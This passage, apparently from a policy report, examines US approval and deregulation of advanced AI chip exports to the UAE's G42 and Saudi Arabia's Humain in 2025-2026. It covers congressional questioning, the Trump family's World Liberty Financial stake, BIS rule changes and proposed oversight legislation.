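Kamlager-Dove asked Kessler about safeguards on 12 June, when he defended a budget request before Huizenga's subcommittee. The administration wanted $303 million for BIS, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In his opening remarks, Huizenga praised the proposed 133% increase in enforcement funding (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing*, 2025). He warned at length about Chinese smuggling but again did not mention the Gulf.

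Kamlager-Dove asked whether the Saudi and Emirati governments had signed any security agreements to stop Chinese entities from diverting American technology or using it remotely. Kessler replied that the governments "are very much aware of the security requirements that we have", according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Kessler added that BIS would have to approve any chips these countries received, and that a key factor would be whether the chips would be secure once deployed.

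This answer did not confirm that the UAE had agreed to anything, since a government can be aware of a requirement without accepting it. Kessler could have cited the "historic commitments" that the White House had claimed from the UAE a month earlier. His second point was stronger, because BIS could refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. But the safeguards would then depend on licence terms that nobody had yet written and that the public would probably never see.

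At the subcommittee's hearing on 20 November, the day after the approvals were announced, Kamlager-Dove still objected that Trump had announced the sales in May "before any security agreements were put in place". She said it was an open question what Humain's security requirements were and whether the sale served American interests, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Ranking Member Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks at South and Central Asia Subcommittee* (2025).

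### Whether China would have filled the gap

The administration mainly argued that the Gulf would buy AI chips from somebody, and that it was better for the United States to be the seller. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the only question was whether China wished it had made these deals, and answered "Yes of course it does." Lutnick said the agreement with the UAE had "strong security guarantees". At the June hearing, Kessler presented the Gulf deals as central to a policy of getting the world to use American chips, alongside export controls that deny American technology to companies like Huawei.

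The seven Democrats replied that China could not have taken the business, because its chips were worse and it made fewer of them than the deals offered. Kessler's own testimony supports them on quantity. He told the subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and that "most or all" would go to companies in China. The UAE's reported quota alone was two and a half times that. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, called 200,000 "a surprisingly small number".

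Kessler warned members not to take much comfort from it, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly. His warning gives the administration a better argument than the one Sacks made. A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips in 2025 may find it expensive to switch to Huawei's in 2030, even if Huawei's are good by then. That is a reason to sell the Gulf some chips early, but it does not settle how many to sell or whether G42 should own them.

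The Democrats also feared that exports on this scale would take chips from American AI developers and move data centres abroad. The research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped at least two million AI chips to its biggest customers in 2024, so the UAE's quota would have equalled up to a quarter of those shipments. Sacks replied that American cloud companies would own and operate the vast majority of the computing power, which fits the reported 80–20 split, and that the UAE would pay for at least as much capacity in the United States.

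If the UAE keeps that promise, that would address much of the complaint about lost investment but less of the worry about control. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, asked how much control the United States would have over chips "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". American ownership helps, since an American company has to obey American law wherever its servers are, but the servers would still depend on Emirati land, electricity and goodwill.

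Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that one of the company's latest systems weighed nearly two tons. In February, an unnamed source had told Reuters that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been traced to several countries, including the UAE. This is a single source's account and does not link the smuggling to any licensed data centre, but it makes Huang's claim too sweeping. The weight of the machines also offers no protection against remote access.

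### Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial

In 2026 the dispute widened from China to the President's finances. On 31 January the Wall Street Journal reported that an investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The public learned of the purchase a year after it took place. It came days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove noted in an August 2026 letter.

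According to a letter published by House Oversight Democrats (2026), which drew on press reports, about $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities, and $31 million went to entities affiliated with Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy. G42's chief executive and its general counsel took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, alongside Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach. MGX, another Abu Dhabi investment firm under Sheikh Tahnoon, invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's digital currency.

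Kamlager-Dove had sought scrutiny of the MGX transaction before the stake became public. In her November remarks, she said she had proposed amending a State Department bill to require an investigation into an "apparent quid pro quo", and that all her Republican colleagues had voted against the amendment.

On 11 February 2026 she, Meeks, Himes and 12 other House Democrats wrote to the Commerce Department's acting inspector general, its internal watchdog. They asked for a review of whether Sheikh Tahnoon's stake had influenced the decision to start approving licences, and whether that decision came from the White House or the department. They also asked whether BIS had assessed the national security effects beforehand, whether any agency had objected, and whether career staff had made the final decisions on individual licences.

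The letter's questions are good ones because internal records could answer most of them. Its account of the exports is weaker. The signatories wrote that Trump had approved 500,000 chips in May 2025 and that 100,000 had been "greenlit for direct sale" to G42, but those figures came from a reported preliminary agreement. G42's only publicly announced licence came six months later and covered the equivalent of 35,000 chips. An investigator would need to examine both the agreement and the licence, since different people may have made those decisions for different reasons.

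The members had to ask the inspector general because Democrats were in the minority and could not open a committee investigation. Kamlager-Dove planned to start one as subcommittee chair once her party regained the majority, according to her office's *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal* (2026).

Meeks led 40 Democratic colleagues in a second letter, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about World Liberty's application for a national bank charter. They asked, among other things, how the Treasury would stop foreign officials from using the chartering process to gain leverage over the American financial system, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *Rep. Gregory W. Meeks Leads Probe into Trump Family’s $500 Million Deal* (2026). Meeks wanted answers by 26 February.

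### Helberg's defence of G42 and the chip sales

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, gave the committee the administration's side on 24 February, a day after G42 announced a plan to track the American chips in its data centres. G42 said the system would verify where the chips were and who physically controlled them, and would show continuously whether their use was authorised. Helberg told the committee that the system would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users, and could give American policymakers "total transparency", Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*. Helberg hoped other countries' companies would copy it.

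If the system works, it would address both remote access and resale, which few of the proposals in Congress did. But G42 had announced only that it intended to build the system. Helberg himself described it as a voluntary pilot, and the announcement came three months after the Commerce Department had approved G42's chips. The system's value will also depend on whether American officials can check the data independently or have to rely on what G42 shows them.

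A Democratic congresswoman asked Helberg about G42's past ties to China. He said that to the best of his knowledge G42 had cut them, that the government had done "very thorough due diligence", and that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" when Washington raised concerns. MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026) does not report him naming those steps. Without knowing what they were, the committee could not tell whether the administration had looked into the transfer of G42's Chinese shares to another firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees.

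Democrats also questioned Helberg about World Liberty. He rejected the suggestion of improper conduct, arguing that it assumed the UAE had obtained technology it would not otherwise have got. He called that assumption "totally not true", "because we want to export AI chips".

Several facts are not what one would expect if the Emiratis had simply bought the licences. The administration openly favoured selling chips to the Gulf. The Saudi company Humain received an approval of the same size on the same day as G42, though the members' allegations about World Liberty concerned only the Emiratis. G42 also had to wait ten months after the investment, and in October the administration approved chips for American companies but not for G42.

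Still, Helberg did not answer the Democrats' question. A government that wants to export AI chips can send them to data centres run by Microsoft or Oracle, as both the Biden and Trump administrations did. A general wish to export does not explain why G42 got the more valuable permission to buy chips for itself. The investment came before the agreement and the licence, but timing alone does not show that the administration approved the chips in return for the money. Proving that would require evidence of how officials reached the decision, such as who first proposed giving G42 its own share and whether anyone in BIS or the intelligence agencies objected.

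## The July 2026 rule giving the UAE easier access to AI chips

On 10 July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licences for AI chips sent to G42, less than eight months after the company won approval to buy American chips for itself. The rule took effect the same day, and export-control law let BIS issue it without asking for public comment. It also made military equipment, satellites and spacecraft easier to export to the UAE.

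### What BIS changed

US export rules put countries into lettered groups, which help determine when an exporter can ship without applying for a licence. The UAE had been in D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which concerns missile technology. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS removed the UAE from both and added it to A:5, the group for the most trusted partners.

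The UAE's removal from D:4 matters mainly for weapons, because it ended special restrictions on American support for the country's missile and drone programmes. Joining A:5 normally gives a country's buyers access to a broad exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some military items, satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power, but in the UAE only recipients on a new approved list can use it. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) describes the change as wider access to exemptions, although some press coverage described all these goods as licence-free for the UAE.

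BIS had been enforcing its licence requirement for AI chips in D:4 countries but not in A:5 countries, so moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would have freed every buyer there from the requirement. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted the recipients it had approved.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
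| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed | Exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | No expiry date |
| MGX | Licence needed | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Any other company | Licence needed | Can ask BIS to add it to the list |

Everyone who will use a licence-free shipment must be on the list, so G42 cannot simply pass its chips to an unlisted company. BIS's controls on forbidden uses and users still apply. But BIS set no limit on how many chips G42 can receive. When the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 in November 2025, it capped the company's purchases and announced security and reporting requirements. Such conditions can be attached to a licence, but these shipments do not need one. The department may have kept the conditions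 in a separate agreement with G42, but the July rule contains none.

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become "U.S. companies", or they must apply again for approval. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes this to mean companies with their headquarters in the United States. BIS did not explain what G42 would have to do to qualify. Moving its headquarters to the United States would bring the parent company more firmly under American law, but Sheikh Tahnoon could presumably remain its chairman.

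Getting onto the list is also quicker than applying for an ordinary licence. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which can object to an ordinary licence, have no stated role. One decision can therefore exempt a company from later reviews in which those departments might have raised concerns.

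BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon's investment firm, which had used World Liberty's digital currency. Tahnoon also chairs G42, so the rule benefited two of his companies.

The July 2026 rule did not benefit Saudi Arabia. In late 2023 the Biden administration had effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*, and in November 2025 Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 had received equal approvals. After July, G42 could import chips without a licence, while Humain still needed one.

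### What the United States got in return

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mainly military reasons for the rule in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The UAE had been a Major Defense Partner since 2024, and it had supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in the 2026 war with Iran. The UAE's ambassador said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026) that only one other country was a Major Defense Partner. BIS also praised the UAE's own export controls and noted that a BIS export control officer is stationed there. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), Freifeld pointed to the new revenue for American technology companies.

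Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had got in return. BIS's announcement does not clarify this. The UAE "reaffirmed" its commitment to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States, but it had made that commitment in May 2025. Reaffirming it isn't a new concession, though it has some value if the United States had begun to doubt the commitment.

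Help in a war has real value, and governments often reward allies for it afterward. But it is a better reason to ease exports of drones and military equipment than to let G42 import unlimited AI chips. The committee's main worry for two years had been G42's relationship with China, but BIS did not mention China in its reasons for the change.

### Kessler's testimony on 14 July

Four days after the rule took effect, Kessler appeared before the full committee, according to its hearing notice (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). He was there to defend a request to raise BIS's budget by $215 million, to $450 million. Legis1 (2026) reported that the increase would pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers.

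Kamlager-Dove asked Kessler whether he or Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with representatives of World Liberty Financial or members of the President's family. Kessler testified that he had not taken part in any such conversation (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests*, 2026). He did not say whether Lutnick, who heads the department, had done so, though he may not have known.

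Other members focused on China. Huizenga pressed Kessler about BIS guidance from May that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Nvidia Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes, and Meeks criticised the use of export controls as leverage in trade talks. Legis1's account of the hearing doesn't mention the UAE.

### The six questions to Lutnick

On 19 August, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks put the unanswered question to Lutnick himself in a letter (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked whether he had ever discussed export policy on the UAE with anyone from World Liberty or the President's family, and whether the President or White House staff had asked him or BIS to reclassify the country. A yes to the second question would show that the idea had not come solely from BIS's specialists, but it would not prove anything improper, since presidents can direct export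 policy.

The members then asked whether the State, Energy and Defense departments had approved the change or whether Commerce had acted alone. They also asked for a description of the review and the documents behind it, including intelligence assessments and any dissents. This request was the most likely to produce new evidence, because the documents should show whether Commerce had overruled officials who warned about G42.

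They also asked what changes in the UAE's conduct, regulations or policies, particularly towards China, had persuaded the department that the risk had gone. BIS had partly answered this in July by praising the UAE's trade controls, but it had not identified any recent change. Lastly, they requested the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion. Fourteen months earlier, Kamlager-Dove had asked Kessler whether such agreements existed and had not received a clear answer.

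The deadline was 2 September. No reply from Lutnick seems to have become public, though he may have answered privately. In November the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee announced that Lutnick had agreed to testify, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Senators could ask him the same questions at the hearing.

Kamlager-Dove and Meeks made one clear mistake in the letter when they wrote that countries in D:3 and D:4 are subject to US arms embargoes. Arms-embargoed countries are in D:5, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, and the UAE was not in that group. Meeks had tried to block American arms sales to the UAE in 2025. The error makes the upgrade look bigger than it was, but none of the six questions depends on it.

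They were also wrong to say that the department had given no justification, since BIS had published several. Their case was stronger on evidence about China, and they were right that the UAE is an unusual member of A:5. BIS placed it there without adding it to the separate groups for members of the four international export-control regimes.

### The November rule on renting chips

BIS tightened the rules on remote access four months later. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China already needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in its May guidance. Renting time on someone else's chips was harder to police. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes a new rule meant to stop companies from getting round the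 controls by renting. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or in Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 3% of the computing power Microsoft had licences for in the UAE by late 2025.

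The rule applies worldwide, so it covers data centres in Saudi Arabia as well as the UAE. It also applies to the companies BIS exempted in July, because BIS put the new control in Part 744 of the export regulations, which the July exemptions expressly leave in force. If G42 plans to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, a supplier that knows this needs a licence again. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked data centres, because BIS adds their computing power together. They also need a licence if they import chips for a permitted purpose and later switch them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

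This closes much of the gap that the July rule had left, at least on paper. The requirement still depends on what the exporter knows, so a Chinese customer using a convincing front company could escape it. Chinese companies can also rent smaller amounts of computing power without triggering it. The licence that BIS gave Microsoft in 2024 was stricter on this point, because it reportedly prohibited training models at any scale for people from embargoed countries.

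BIS also cited diversion risks when it extended its chip licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes includes no similar tightening for the UAE's approved recipients. BIS formally abolished most of the AI diffusion rule, including its export classification for model weights. The rules therefore have no specific classification for the weights that American companies may keep in Gulf data centres. McCaul's ENFORCE Act was meant to let BIS fill much the same gap in 2024.

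### Would the AI Overwatch Act reach the Gulf?

The committee's most ambitious attempt to gain a say over chip sales is Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which it approved 42–2 in January 2026. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, the bill sets two levels of chip performance. Exporters would need a licence to sell chips above the lower level and could not sell chips above the higher one to "countries of concern". Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution, which Mast compared to the controls on arms sales.

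Meeks supported the bill, though he would have preferred an outright ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Sacks opposed it, endorsing a claim that it would handicap Trump's strategy towards China. Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted "present", thought it would start to turn Congress into a regulator and that "Congress is not a good regulator." He suggested moving the review to the start of the application process so that it wouldn't delay chip production. A buyer planning a data centre also needs to know early whether Congress might stop the chips.

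The bill probably wouldn't let Congress block chip sales to the Gulf. Members debated it as a response to China, and it would be odd for the United States to call the UAE a country of concern while treating it as a Major Defense Partner. Even if the bill were extended to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, Congress would also have to reverse the July exemptions, because the largest UAE buyers no longer need licences. The President could still veto a joint resolution.

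The bill does not appear to have become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

### Whether the committee could publish the Gulf files

In November Mast showed that the committee could do more with its existing powers by releasing information on AI chip licences. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS had approved their licences.

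The documents also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The committee said Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Meeks accused BIS of approving licences with little scrutiny. BIS replied that several agencies take part in these decisions, and Nvidia said its approvals had come with strict conditions after a review of more than six months.

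The figures are for approved sales, not deliveries. Kessler told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official, said more than 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. His figure matches the four companies' 31% share of approvals, but it cannot be taken as a share of actual shipments.

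The committee voted to publish the data under the Export Control Reform Act, which it said allows disclosure when secrecy would be against the national interest. This test, as the committee described it, is not limited to China, so members could vote to release files on the chips BIS licensed for Microsoft, G42 and Humain. Those files might show how many chips each company requested and how seriously the exporter took the risk of diversion.

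The security conditions would be more valuable still, but the committee might have to ask for them separately. The export law's provision on reporting licence data to Congress, reproduced by the legal database CustomsMobile, lists the buyer, location, estimated value, decision and results of any checks on how the buyer used the goods, but not the licence conditions. For chips sent since July, there may be no licence file at all. BIS expects the UAE rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, which would leave the committee fewer to read. A company's request to join the approved list would leave a record, but a request covering years of purchases need not describe each shipment.

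Politics is a bigger obstacle than the law. Both parties are worried about chip sales to China, but the committee's Republicans voted against Kamlager-Dove's attempt in 2025 to require an investigation of the MGX transaction. She has promised to open one as subcommittee chair if Democrats hold the majority when the new House meets in January 2027. Democrats would then have the votes to issue subpoenas and publish export records without Republican support. The White House could still resist handing over its internal discussions, but the committee has a clear legal right to see licence applications. G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027, and a new majority could ask for the evidence before BIS decides whether to renew it.
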